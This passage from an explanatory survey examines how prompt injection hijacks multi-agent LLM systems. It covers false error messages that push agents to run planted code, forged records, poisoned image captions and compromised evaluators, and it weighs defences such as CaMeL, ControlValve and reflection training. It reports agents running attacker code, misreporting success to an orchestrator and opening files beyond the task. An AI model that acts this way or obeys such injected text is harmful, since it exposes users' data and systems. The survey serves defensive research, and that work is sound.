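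In the harmless version of the task, the same systems opened ordinary web pages 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks through a local file succeeded in 97% of trials on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, but in at most 8% on MetaGPT. On AutoGen, a screenshot of the malicious page worked in up to 65% of trials despite containing no machine-readable text, so a filter that scanned only text would have missed it. Later that year, the security firm Trail of Bits released its own demonstrations of multi-agent hijacking in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025).

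The gap between Triedman and colleagues' attack and the earlier injections doesn't establish a new kind of weakness in multi-agent systems, as they claim, because the attacks also differed in other ways. The earlier texts were open orders to give an outsider control of the computer, and the agents had to produce the code for it. With the false errors, the request sounded like part of the job and the harmful code was already in the file. A disguised request might also beat an open one with a single agent, as it did with the forged server logs. The text used on MetaGPT even included an instruction for the agent to run the file itself, with no other agent involved.

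The attack had its highest mean success rate in the fixed-order version of AutoGen, where agents take turns and no orchestrator chooses between them. This complicates the idea that the attacker hijacks the choice of agent. Every agent could see part of the shared history, which was enough for the false error to reach the agent that runs code when its turn came. Controlling the order of agents is therefore unlikely to stop the attack unless something also controls what each agent does on its turn.

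### When one agent refuses

GPT-4o never gave an outsider control of the computer when a user directly asked it to, but systems built on it ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of the web trials. In several logged runs, an agent recognised the danger but the system continued.

In one Crew AI run, an agent noted that running the file could be a security risk and decided to simulate reading it, using harmless made-up contents. This did not answer the user's question, so the agent concluded that its approach had failed and went back to the real file. It got the same false error again, and the system eventually ran the code. In several other Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the code but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator acted on this metadata rather than on the warnings in the data, and told the coding agent to run the code.

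In one AutoGen run, an ordinary injection led the agents to run a dangerous command without any false error. The coding agent refused to help and advised the user to check the computer for malware. The code-running agent then correctly reported that it had found no code to run, and asked for some. The file agent replied with an example of the dangerous command, labelled as something not to execute, and the code-running agent executed it. In another run, the agents finished a harmless task and, with nothing left to do, opened other files in the same folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

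The paper gives no rate for such runs, so they may be rare, but they show why a refusal is a weak safeguard inside a recovery loop. The rest of the system treats the refusal as a failed step, and the loop looks for another way to complete it. To prevent this, the surrounding software would have to treat "unsafe" differently from "failed" and stop the task.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

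The problem goes beyond refusals and can arise even when each agent follows a plan that nothing it reads can change. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) studies agents protected by CaMeL, a design in which a model writes the plan as a program before the agent reads any untrusted text. A separate model with no access to tools processes that text later. The aim is control-flow integrity, meaning that a run can only follow paths set in advance from the user's request and other trusted information.

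The researchers built a system of three such agents on GPT-5.2. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to also send the details to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original plans. But the orchestrator's plan put the summary inside its instruction to the notification agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. The notification agent therefore planned two messages, one to the colleague and one to the attacker.

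Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Their proof covers systems in which agents call one another as tools and at least one tool returns untrusted text. It assumes that a user can ask any agent to return a tool's result, or to use one tool's result in a call to another. The agent that reads the untrusted text must have either a sub-agent below it or a parent above it:

- If it has a sub-agent, some request will lead it to put the text into the sub-agent's instructions.
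- If it has a parent, some request will lead the parent to collect the text and then call the same agent again, with instructions based on that text.

In both cases an outsider's text affects what an agent plans to do. The second case has the same structure as a retry, in which an agent reports a problem and its parent sends it back with new instructions.

The proof shows that at least one request exposes the system, but not that such requests are common. In 949 tests per model with standard injections, when each agent was protected separately, 0.5% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1, 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none on the other three models. Every successful attack had passed from one agent to another as part of an instruction. When the researchers made agents pass outside text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner could not read, no attacks succeeded.

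### Evidence from newer models

Current models resist standard injections much better than those of early 2025. Without CaMeL protection, the same 949 standard injections succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. However, the 2025 systems also resisted such attacks while acting on false error reports. Three newer sets of results are for attacks closer to the original one, but each used a different setting as well as different models.

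In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026), none of the agents was malicious, and the attacker controlled only web content. The agents, built with Crew AI, tried to buy a product and hit an error at checkout. The user had told them to look online for known fixes if anything went wrong. The attacker had planted a forum post that recommended saving the details of the current login session to a file and uploading it to a checking service, which the attacker also ran. In the multi-agent version, the agent that found the post passed the job to a file agent without the context showing that the file was sensitive. The researchers also ran the task with a single agent that had all the tools.

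| Model | Attack success, several agents | Attack success, one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 75% |

Each figure covers 36 runs, a third of them with extra safety instructions and a third with a planning step before the task. The safety instructions stopped every attack on Sonnet 4.6, and multi-agent attacks succeeded in about 87% of its other runs. On multi-agent GPT systems, 22 of the 26 failed attacks failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool. The same confusion would also have ruined legitimate work, so the reversal on GPT-5.2 is not a sign of greater safety.

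Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of runs across both designs but lost the session data in 32%. It must therefore have given a warning in most of the successful attacks, though a warning is little help once the data is gone. The user's instruction to apply fixes found online also made the attack easier.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) studied what happens when one agent reads for another. The researchers hid forged records among genuine ones and asked questions that the genuine records answered. The test used false evidence, not error messages, but the handover is the same. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5 as orchestrator, gave the forged answer in 1 of 180 cases when it read the files itself. When it delegated the reading to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, it did so in 20 or 75 cases, depending on the forgery. Delegating raised the count for OpenAI's Codex from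 0 to 44 on one forgery. When the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, there was at most one error in 180 cases.

Each forged record lacked a reference line that the genuine ones had. Opus 5 pointed this out in all 180 cases when it read the most elaborate forgery itself, but Haiku mentioned it in only 96 of its reports. The omission explains only part of the harm, because Opus 5 still accepted the forgery in 21 of the 96 cases where Haiku did mention the missing line. The title's claim about the weakest agent is too broad. On a different forgery, Codex gave the wrong answer in 172 of 180 cases when it read the record itself, so delegation could hardly make its results worse. Explicit injected instructions failed in every setting where the researchers tried them.

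The newest test, in *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), focuses on replanning. It uses 14 tasks in which an unexpected obstacle forces a change of plan, and 14 attacker goals. One sub-agent, the file agent, was itself malicious, which gives the attacker far more control than a planted file does. The attacker succeeded in 533 of 820 trials against an undefended Magentic-One running on GPT-5.6-sol.

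Their experiments also help explain when a failure report is more dangerous than a success report. In one version of their system, the planner reads what a failed agent writes but never sees a successful agent's output. On two GPT-5.6 models, attacks on this version that always reported failure succeeded about twice as often as those that always reported success. On DeepSeek-v4-pro the rates were similar, partly because the planner often dropped the malicious agent. When the researchers replaced the written failure report with a choice from a fixed list of causes, and let the attacker choose what to report, successful attacks on GPT-5.6-sol fell from 199 to 63 out of 820. Much of the danger in a failure report therefore came from letting the agent write freely to the planner.

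### Checking whether a step is relevant

One possible defence is to have a model check, before each step, whether the step serves the user's request. This should catch an instruction to email a stranger during a code search. A false error report is harder to catch because it changes which steps appear relevant. If the user wants a file's contents and the file agent reports that the file must be run to display them, running it looks like the obvious next step. The checker would have to establish whether the report was true, which it can't do independently if it reads only the agents' conversation.

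In Wang and Mannby's tests on Claude Code, an orchestrator made 15 errors in 40 cases when it relied on the sub-agent, and none in 40 when told to read the original record itself. A general warning that the files might be unreliable worked about as well, with one error in 40. It is less clear that reading the source would help with a false error, because the false error is in the source itself.

Mallick and colleagues tested a check on whether each agent's output satisfied its instructions. When the malicious agent always claimed success, the check cut successful attacks to about a quarter on both GPT-5.6 models. Most of the attacks that still succeeded aimed to get the malicious agent's work reassigned to a particular agent. The check correctly rejected the malicious agent's output, but the planner's recovery step then completed the attack by giving the work to another capable agent, the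 one the attacker wanted.

### ControlValve and its cost

Jha, Triedman and colleagues later designed ControlValve, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes in two stages. Before the agents see any untrusted content, a model draws up a graph of which agent may follow which and writes rules in ordinary language for each permitted move. While the task runs, software checks every move against the graph, and a model then judges whether the instruction and its context obey the rules for that move. If a move fails, the system may choose a different agent, but only one that the graph allows.

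For the price file, the graph might allow a move from the file agent to a writing agent and then to a mail agent. A false error could not bring in the code-running agent, because no permitted move leads to it. If the user had also asked for a calculation that needed code, the graph would have to allow a move to the code-running agent. Only the written rules could then stop a false error from bringing it in, and the model that wrote them may have made them too loose.

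Mallick and colleagues' tests show how much each part contributes.

| System | GPT-5.6-sol: attacks succeeded / tasks completed | GPT-5.6-terra: attacks succeeded / tasks completed | DeepSeek-v4-pro: attacks succeeded / tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defence | 65% / 91% | 52% / 79% | 50% / 84% |
| ControlValve, graph only | 58% / 76% | 41% / 69% | 40% / 56% |
| ControlValve, graph and rules | 30% / 54% | 20% / 34% | 21% / 54% |

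The completion figures come from separate runs without an attacker, 70 for each system and model. The graph alone stopped few attacks on GPT-5.6-sol, as the fixed-order result from 2025 would suggest. The rules accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks on all three models. They also caused most of the drop in completed tasks on the two GPT models, but on DeepSeek-v4-pro the graph caused nearly all of that drop.

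ControlValve was strongest against the kind of harm in the 2025 experiments. On GPT-5.6-sol, it cut the share of attacks that ran a planted data-stealing script from 83% to 1%, and the share that ran an encryption script from 84% to zero. It did much worse when the attacker wanted the system to leave something out. Attempts to have a necessary agent dropped succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 54% without any defence. ControlValve's rules apply only to instructions the orchestrator gives, so they can't detect that a necessary instruction is missing.

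Much of the performance loss was in error recovery. In tasks where an agent or tool failed partway through, completion on GPT-5.6-sol dropped from 96% to 48%. These figures probably overstate the loss in everyday use, because every task in the benchmark required a change of plan, and the researchers designed the benchmark to test a rival system. ControlValve would block fewer legitimate steps in routine tasks that go as expected.

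Mallick and colleagues consider two ways of making ControlValve more flexible and find a serious problem with each. The graph could include every agent that might be needed if something went wrong, but it would then permit most of what an attacker wants. Alternatively, the system could draw up a new graph after each failure, based on what the agents have reported so far, but a false error report could then influence the restrictions meant to contain it.

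## Evaluators that read the attacker's content

ControlValve's written rules protect a system only if the model that applies them judges correctly. Many recovery loops depend on a similar judge, the evaluator. An evaluator can detect that an attacker has hijacked the agent and return the agent to the user's task. But if the evaluator also reads the attacker's text, it may approve the hijacked attempt, or reject a good one and give advice that helps the attacker.

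*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects on web agents running on GPT-4o, using 200 attack tasks written for mock classifieds, shopping and forum sites. In the main tests, the attacker was an ordinary seller or poster who could make imperceptible changes to one picture in their own listing. A small open model captioned the pictures for the agent, and the changes made it write the attacker's words instead. Some of these captions contained false information, such as a wrong price or seller, and others contained instructions, such as to add the item to the basket.

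The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete without an attack, and started each task on the page with the altered picture. The attack success rates therefore apply to agents that are certain to encounter the attack, and would be lower for agents that might never visit the page.

### Tracing the attacker's influence

Wu and colleagues drew each agent as a graph. The nodes are its components, such as the captioner, the model that chooses actions and the evaluator. An edge runs from one component to another if the second reads the first one's output. Each edge e has a weight:

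λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

Here c is the message that passes along the edge, and AdvIn(c) is its adversarial influence, the highest attack success rate the message could lead to if the attacker interfered with nothing further along. In these tests it was 1 or 0. A caption or a piece of advice scored 1 if a model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal. An edge that the agent did not use in a given run scored 0. E is the average over runs, so the weight is the share of runs in which the message could lead to the attacker's goal.

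The attacker's text appeared in 92% of the captions, so the edge from the captioner to the acting model has a weight of 0.92. The acting model's actions served the attacker in 31% of runs, so the next edge has a weight of 0.31. The acting model therefore resisted about two-thirds of the malicious captions.

A weight depends only on what happens earlier in the graph, so the researchers could add an evaluator after the acting model without remeasuring the earlier edges. An evaluator that reads only trustworthy information should lower the weight, because it can block some of the bad actions. One that reads the attacker's page adds an edge with a weight of 1, which gives the attacker a second way to influence the agent.

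### What the evaluator removed and added

The first design was a version of Reflexion that allowed two attempts and had the evaluator write the reflection after a rejection. The second was a tree search whose value function chose among up to three proposed actions. To simulate an uncompromised judge, the researchers gave the judge an accurate caption while the agent read the attacker's caption.

| Who read the attacker's caption | Attack success with an evaluator | Attack success with tree search |
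|---|---|---|
| The agent (no judge in the system) | 31% | 31% |
| The agent, but not the judge | 25% | 26% |
| The agent and the judge | 36% | 38% |
| The judge, but not the agent | 8% | 8% |

The clean evaluator lowered the attack's success rate only from 31% on first attempts to 25% after retries. It had an accurate description of the picture but still accepted the hijacked attempts that made up 18 of the 31 percentage points. It rejected the other 13, and none of its reflections contained the attacker's goal. However, the agent read the same malicious caption on its second attempt, which added 7 points.

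When the evaluator also read the malicious caption, it accepted hijacked first attempts in 21% of runs. The other 15 points of the 36% attack success rate must have come from second attempts. Only 6% of runs had a reflection that pointed toward the attacker's goal, so at least 9 of those 15 points came from runs with harmless reflections. Much of the damage came just from sending the agent back to a page that could hijack it.

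The last row shows that an attacker can succeed through the evaluator alone. The agent read accurate captions, but the evaluator rejected some of its good attempts and, in 9% of runs, wrote a reflection that served the attacker. The attack succeeded in 8% of runs, so the agent followed nearly all of these reflections, compared with about a third of the malicious captions. The sample is small, with about 16 successes from 18 reflections, but it suggests that an agent may trust its own evaluator's criticism more than the page the criticism is based on.

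Tree search failed in a slightly different way. Even an agent with accurate information sometimes proposes an action that happens to help the attacker, and an attacked value function can score that action highest. A wider search would include more of these actions among the candidates.

The paper's summary reports the harm from attacked judges as relative increases of 15% and 20%, which amount to 5 and 7 percentage points. With 200 tasks, the difference between two rates of about 30% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, assuming independent runs. Chance could therefore explain the difference between having no judge and having a clean or attacked one. The difference between a clean judge and an attacked one is better supported, at 11 points for the evaluator and 12 for tree search. The 8% is also unlikely to be chance, because the agent would rarely reach the attacker's goals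 by accident.

These rates are for a model from May 2024 and are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work today. The more lasting result is that the same evaluator can help or harm, depending on whether the attacker can influence what it reads.

That is hard to control in practice. The experiment protected the judge by giving it a correct caption, but a working system would have to get one somehow. Wu and colleagues tried having GPT-4o caption each picture separately and overrule any text that disagreed, which cut the success of the original attack to almost zero. But 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures, so the check needed many extra model calls. The check also exposed GPT-4o to the attacker's picture. In a separate test, GPT-4o produced malicious captions 38% of the time for pictures altered to fool it directly.

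### Critics that share the planner's model

An evaluator can also miss an attack when it never reads the attacker's text and sees only a plan that the text has already changed. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same model. The attacker's text reached the planner disguised as a tool result or document. It replaced the goal, reordered the priorities, supplied false facts or redefined the agent's role. The critic then received the user's goal, the plan and the executor's output, and labelled the plan aligned, drifted or unsafe. The experiment covered nine models and four tasks in 3,479 runs.

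On GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the critic passed at least 95% of attacked plans under every type of attack. Yet these plans differed by 45% to 77% from the ones the models wrote without an attack, measured by how many steps had changed. Some of that could be harmless variation, so Wang had two other models score how well 200 of the plans matched the user's goal. Plans written without an attack scored 1.00, while attacked plans that the critic had passed averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. When asked to criticise its own plan for alignment with the goal, the same model detected none of the attacks.

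Wang calls this a "correlated-agent blind spot" and argues that the planner and the critic have the same bias because they share a model. The results show that self-criticism can fail completely, but they do not establish this explanation. GPT-5's critic also shared its planner's model, yet it flagged 68% of attacked plans. Llama-3.3-70B was both one of the models under attack and one of the two supposedly independent judges. Its scores as a judge agreed closely with the other judge's, so it must have marked down plans that it had passed as a critic. The critic's instructions, or what it had to read, may have mattered more than the shared model.

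The paper's definition of attack success is also misleading. It counts an attack as successful when the critic flags the plan as drifted or unsafe, and as stealthy when the critic passes it, so the two rates always add up to 100%. GPT-5's "attack success rate" of 68%, the highest of the models, is therefore the share of attacks that its critic caught, yet Wang concludes from it that more capable models are more vulnerable. GPT-5's plans changed by 52% to 57% under attack, no more than those of the two models whose critics caught almost nothing.

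Wang proposes having a different model write its own plan and flagging large differences between the two plans. This detected 71% to 89% of attacks on GPT-4o and all of those on Llama. However, it also flagged every plan from DeepSeek-R1 under two of the attacks, even though, by Wang's own measure, those attacks had not changed the plans at all. The check may partly be detecting that two models plan differently, in which case it would also flag many plans that no attacker had touched. Using a second model may still be a good idea, but these detection rates are weak evidence for it.

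### How much damage bad criticism does

An agent can reject what its evaluator writes. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models abandon a correct answer after misleading criticism. The models answered questions without tools, so none took a harmful action. The researchers told each model to assess the criticism carefully and change its answer only if warranted.

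Some judges criticised every answer, as an overzealous but honest evaluator might. Others criticised only correct answers, so they had to know which answers were correct. The table gives accuracy after one round of criticism on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Criticism | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 97.6% |
| A bare claim that the answer was wrong | 76.0% | about 93% |
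| Invented studies and statistics, for every answer | 54.6% | 95.4% |
| Invented studies and statistics, for correct answers only | 52.6% | 94.6% |
| Invented claims in a conversational style, for every answer | 63.6% | 91.3% |

GPT-4o lost about a fifth of its accuracy when a judge merely claimed that it was wrong. Criticising every answer corrected some errors, but GPT-4o had few to correct. When the criticism cited invented evidence, it corrected about 2 answers in every 100 and turned about 44 from right to wrong. o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, lost far less accuracy under every kind of criticism.

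A better critic can also do more harm if its criticism is deceptive. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when it criticised its own answers with invented evidence, and to 60.4% when the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote the criticism. A more capable evaluator will therefore not help if an attacker can control its conclusions.

The test closest to a poisoned recovery loop used judges that quoted real web pages. Ming and colleagues collected 1,282 questions for which a search agent had found plausible support for a wrong answer in all three searches. Most of the models lost more than half their accuracy after receiving criticism that cited these pages, though o4-mini was the main exception. Such a judge resembles CRITIC, which puts search results directly into the critique. An attacker could influence this kind of judge by controlling a page that it finds, without controlling the judge itself.

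The result probably overstates how easily the models were misled, because the researchers kept only questions for which there was evidence for a wrong answer. Some of these questions arguably have two defensible answers. For example, one asks which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material, and the expected answer is plastic bottles. But the judge could cite a refinery whose petroleum product is used to make aluminium for cans, so a model that changed its answer after reading this had some reason to.

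### When more reasoning helps

o4-mini's results fit a larger body of evidence that thinking for longer can protect a model. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how much reasoning OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did before answering. They did not train the models against the attacks they tested. In one test, the model received a question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word instead. As reasoning increased, attack success fell to zero in most settings. It also approached zero when the model read a series of web results with the instructions in the last one.

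More reasoning did not always help. When it was unclear whether a request broke the rules, attackers could reword it until answering seemed acceptable, and more reasoning made little difference. In some arithmetic tests, attacks at first became more successful as reasoning increased, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to work out what the attacker wanted. Attackers could also use prompts that made the model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. The researchers note that a monitor could look for unusually short reasoning.

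*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in 12 open models. The researchers fixed the length of the reasoning by cutting the model off at a set number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and prompting it to continue if it stopped early. When they raised that number from 100 to 16,000, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%.

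The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the model's prompt, which told it not to follow any instructions in the data. The extra reasoning helped the model apply this clear rule. In both studies, the planted instructions were also unrelated to the user's task, which made them fairly easy to recognise. A false error message that recommends a plausible repair does not break such an obvious rule, so these results may not apply to it.

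The benefit also reversed when the researchers let models call tools while still reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every case with a limit of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. The open models had no built-in way to do this, so the researchers simulated it with a prompt. The 100-token limit may also have left little room for any tool call, safe or unsafe. The problem is still real for recovery loops, because longer reasoning gives a model more time to reject an instruction, but also more opportunities to obey it if the model can act before it finishes reasoning.

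Newer work suggests that the model's response to an injection is often determined during this reasoning. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in an agent's response is already settled when the agent has finished reading the injection. Turning reasoning on lowered that share by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.46), while changing only the sampling settings made almost no difference. Most of the agents that obeyed an injection had discussed it early in their reasoning, but so had nearly half of those that resisted, so early discussion is a poor sign of whether an agent will resist.

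### Training on analysed failures

The strongest evidence for reflection comes from an experiment that changed what models learn to reason about. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to resist injections and called the result SR-Agent. They started from records of agents completing tasks correctly and planted malicious instructions in some of the tool results. At each step, they collected three actions the untrained agent would have taken, some of which followed the attacker's instructions.

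The researchers then gave these three actions and the correct one to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote a reflection. The reflection restated the user's goal, pointed out any injection, and explained what each action would lead to and why the correct one was better. The researchers trained the agent to write this kind of reflection and then take the correct action.

To test the method, they used software that learned by trial and error to write more effective injections against each version of the model. On Qwen3-8B, the final attack success rates were:

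- 17% for the full SR-Agent;
- 65% for a version whose training reflections covered the user's goal and the injection but did not compare the actions;
- 60% for a version trained on the correct actions with no reflections.

Learning to restate the goal and point out the injection was no better than having no reflections. The model improved only when the reflections also connected the attack to a choice between actions.

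AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time against the original Qwen3-8B, but only 1.1% against SR-Agent. With reasoning switched off, SR-Agent's rate rose to 14.3%, so most of the protection came from reasoning at the time of the decision. SR-Agent also completed fewer tasks than the original model when there were no attacks, 51.6% compared with 60.8%. A version based on Llama-3.1-8B completed more tasks without attacks than its original model, 37.1% compared with 27.8%, and its attack success rate fell from 7.6% to 1.3%.

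These results support ordinary self-criticism less than the name SR-Agent suggests, because the reflections used in training came from a stronger model that already knew the correct action. An evaluator in a working recovery loop has neither advantage, and an attacker may have influenced its view of what went wrong. SR-Agent also learns before deployment and does not store new lessons from live failures. The experiments covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear how much a stronger model would gain.

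The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible, because reflection helps when the evaluator has a reliable reference to compare with the attacker's text, such as a clear rule, an accurate description of the page or training on correct actions. In the experiments where reflection failed, the evaluator often had no such reference or had one that the attacker had corrupted. If a caption gives a false price, an evaluator that relies on the caption will approve the wrong purchase, however long it reasons. It might catch the error if it also read the price elsewhere on the page.

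### Warnings and stops

A correct judgement protects the user only if it changes what the agent does. GPT-5.5 obeyed some error messages that it had itself flagged as suspicious, and the software that runs an agent can similarly fail to act on an evaluator's warnings. If an evaluator catches 90% of attacks but the software stops the agent after only one warning in ten, the system blocks 9% of attacks. A perfect evaluator would raise this to only 10%, while stopping the agent after every warning would raise it to 90%.

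Evaluators in recovery loops typically can't halt the agent because they are meant to improve results, so a rejection only leads to another attempt. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) found that halting the agent when a warning was raised cut attack success from 48.3% to 10.8%, mainly in tests where the attacker could alter the agent's plan directly.

An evaluator that reads a finished trajectory can reject it only after the agent has acted. If the agent in the price-file example has already emailed the summary to an outside address, rejecting the attempt will not bring the email back, and a second attempt might send another copy. The rates for Wu and colleagues' Reflexion agent do not count a hijacked first attempt as a successful attack if the evaluator rejects it and the second attempt is clean. That is reasonable when the attacker's goal is a wrong final answer,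 because the user never sees the rejected one. If the goal is a comment or a purchase on a live site, the harm may already have happened. To prevent it, the check must come after the agent proposes the action and before the software carries it out.

Letting the evaluator stop the agent also gives some of that power to anyone who can mislead the evaluator. In Wu and colleagues' tests, an attacked evaluator rejected good attempts and approved bad ones. If every rejection ended the task, an attacker could use false alarms to keep the agent from finishing legitimate work. For a payment or a transfer of private data, a needless stop is usually less harmful than a wrong approval, since the user can review the proposed action and allow it. For routine steps such as opening a file, frequent false alarms would remove much of the benefit of a recovery loop.

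## Why a bias that survives the first correction tends to stay

A recovery loop gives an agent several chances to correct itself. If a poisoned document misleads the first plan, any of the next few tool results may contradict it. But the later rounds add much protection only if they correct errors about as well as the first. In September 2026, Zang and colleagues measured each round separately and found that most of the correction happened in the first.

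They adapted 112 tasks from existing benchmarks, covering 16 domains such as finance, healthcare and online shopping. In each task, a user asks the agent to judge material from an outsider, such as a loan application or a product description. The attacker controls only this material and wants a particular verdict. The agent also has tools whose results the attacker can't change, and together those results contain enough evidence to refute that verdict. In one task, a freelancer with irregular income and a mortgage applies for a loan, and the attacker wants the agent to recommend approving it directly. A lending-policy lookup and an affordability check both return reasons not to approve it directly.

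The agents ran on GPT-5.1 in four designs: ReAct and adapted versions of Self-Refine, Reflexion and CRITIC. The researchers put three existing kinds of attack text into the material. They then tracked each adversarial direction (a plan or judgement that favours the attacker's aim over the user's) and recorded the round, if any, in which the agent corrected it.

| Round | Share of remaining directions corrected | Left out of 100 | Left out of 100 if every round corrected 46% |
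|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 12.8% | 47 | 29 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 44 | 16 |

About 44% of biases survive all three rounds (0.540 × 0.872 × 0.929). If every round had corrected 46%, as the first did, only about 16% would survive (0.540³). Of every 100 biases, 56 are corrected, 46 of them in the first round. The calculated 44% agrees with the average attack success rate of 43.5% that the researchers measured.

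### Weaker rounds or harder cases

The rates could fall even if every round were equally effective, because the first round removes the directions that are easiest to correct and leaves a harder set for the second. Suppose that 47% of directions are easy and 53% are hard, and that every round corrects 91% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones. The overall rates would then be about 46%, 13% and 7%, as in the experiment.

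Zang and colleagues tested this by forcing the adversarial direction to stay in place during one round, even if the agent would have corrected it, and letting the later rounds run normally. This intervention, which they call suppression, raised attack success by 29.9 percentage points when applied in the first round, 9.0 in the second, and 3.8 in the third.

The first of these figures was almost certain to be the largest, because suppression mainly affects directions that the round would have corrected, and those were about 46, 7 and 3 in every 100. The size of the first figure is therefore better evidence than the order. If the later rounds were just as good at correcting easy cases, they would have caught nearly all of the 46 that the researchers forced through. In the example with easy and hard cases, attack success would have risen by only about 3 points. It actually rose by 30, so roughly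 two-thirds of those directions lasted to the end.

Suppression may make later rounds look weaker than they are, because it leaves a record of the agent seeing contrary evidence and keeping its view. This may be why suppressing the second round added 9.0 points, even though that round normally corrected only about 7 directions in 100.

The researchers also tried the opposite intervention, cleaning, which replaced the adversarial direction with a corrected one. Cleaning worked best in the first round, where it cut attack success by 13.7 points but still left it at about 30%. The attacker's material remained part of the task, so the agent often returned to the attacker's verdict after a correct revision.

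In all these tests, the attacker's text was there before the first plan. The first round might have done well only because it encountered the attack first, so the researchers also introduced the same text later. Attack success was 43.5% when the text came before planning, and 38.7%, 34.4% and 29.9% when it came after one, two and three rounds. In every condition, the agent had the same number of feedback rounds after the text arrived. The text therefore worked best when it could shape the first plan. An agent that reads it later may already have a sound plan and some evidence, which also tend to persist.

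A smaller experiment shows why it was important to keep the number of later rounds equal. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) put an injection into one of the first five tool results of agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate fell from 60% for the first result to zero for the fourth and fifth. But the tasks needed only three tool calls, and in at least 13 of the 20 trials for each later position, the agent finished before it reached the injection. Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, which would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. This would protect the agent less in a longer task, or one prolonged by errors, because the agent would read more of the later results.

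### What keeps the bias in place

Zang and colleagues then varied three conditions that might help an adversarial direction survive.

| Condition | Version | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| History the agent sees | Full | 43.5% |
| | Truncated to the task and the previous round | 30.7% |
| | Full, with support for the attacker's direction neutralised | 27.2% |
| First plan | Opposed to the attacker's direction | 6.0% |
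| | Neutral | 17.3% |
| | Mildly biased towards it | 45.1% |
| | Strongly biased towards it | 37.4% |
| Evidence against the attacker | None | 58.8% |
| | Whatever the agent finds | 43.5% |
| | Everything the tools contain | 18.3% |

Attacks succeeded slightly less often with the neutralised history, which kept its full structure, than with the truncated one. The problem is therefore mainly the record's content rather than its length. Truncation is easier in practice because neutralising a record requires knowing which passages are biased.

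For the second comparison, the researchers wrote the first plans themselves and left the attacker's material and the first tool result unchanged. A mildly biased plan kept the user's criteria but leaned towards the attacker's verdict, while a strongly biased one largely ignored them. The first round corrected 52.0% of the strongly biased plans but only 44.2% of the mildly biased ones. The strong bias was probably easier to correct because it conflicted more openly with the task, so an attacker may do better by aiming for a mild one.

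The 6.0% for a plan that opposed the attacker is hard to reconcile with the 29.9% for text that arrived after three clean rounds, when the agent should also have had a sound plan. The plans the researchers wrote may have opposed the attacker more firmly than the ones agents write for themselves.

The third comparison shows that agents often failed to find evidence that their tools could have provided. A plan biased towards approving a loan may lead the agent to look for fewer reasons to refuse it, though the researchers did not test this. They also assumed that the tools were trustworthy. An attacker who controlled a tool, as in the experiments with forged errors, could withhold the evidence.

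Language models also have trouble recovering from their mistakes when there is no attacker. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models and found that they scored 39% lower on average when the details of a task came over several turns. The models made assumptions early, relied on them too heavily and did not recover from errors.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. An agent revising a plan can't ignore its earlier work so easily,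 because it needs to know what it has already done.

The effect is easy to overestimate. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B in the household game ALFWorld. The model succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions in the record, but in only 6.7% of runs where failures made up at least 40% of the record. Much of this gap is probably due to harder tasks. When the researchers inserted failed actions into otherwise identical runs, success fell only 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they inserted neutral text of equal length.

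### An attack aimed at the first round

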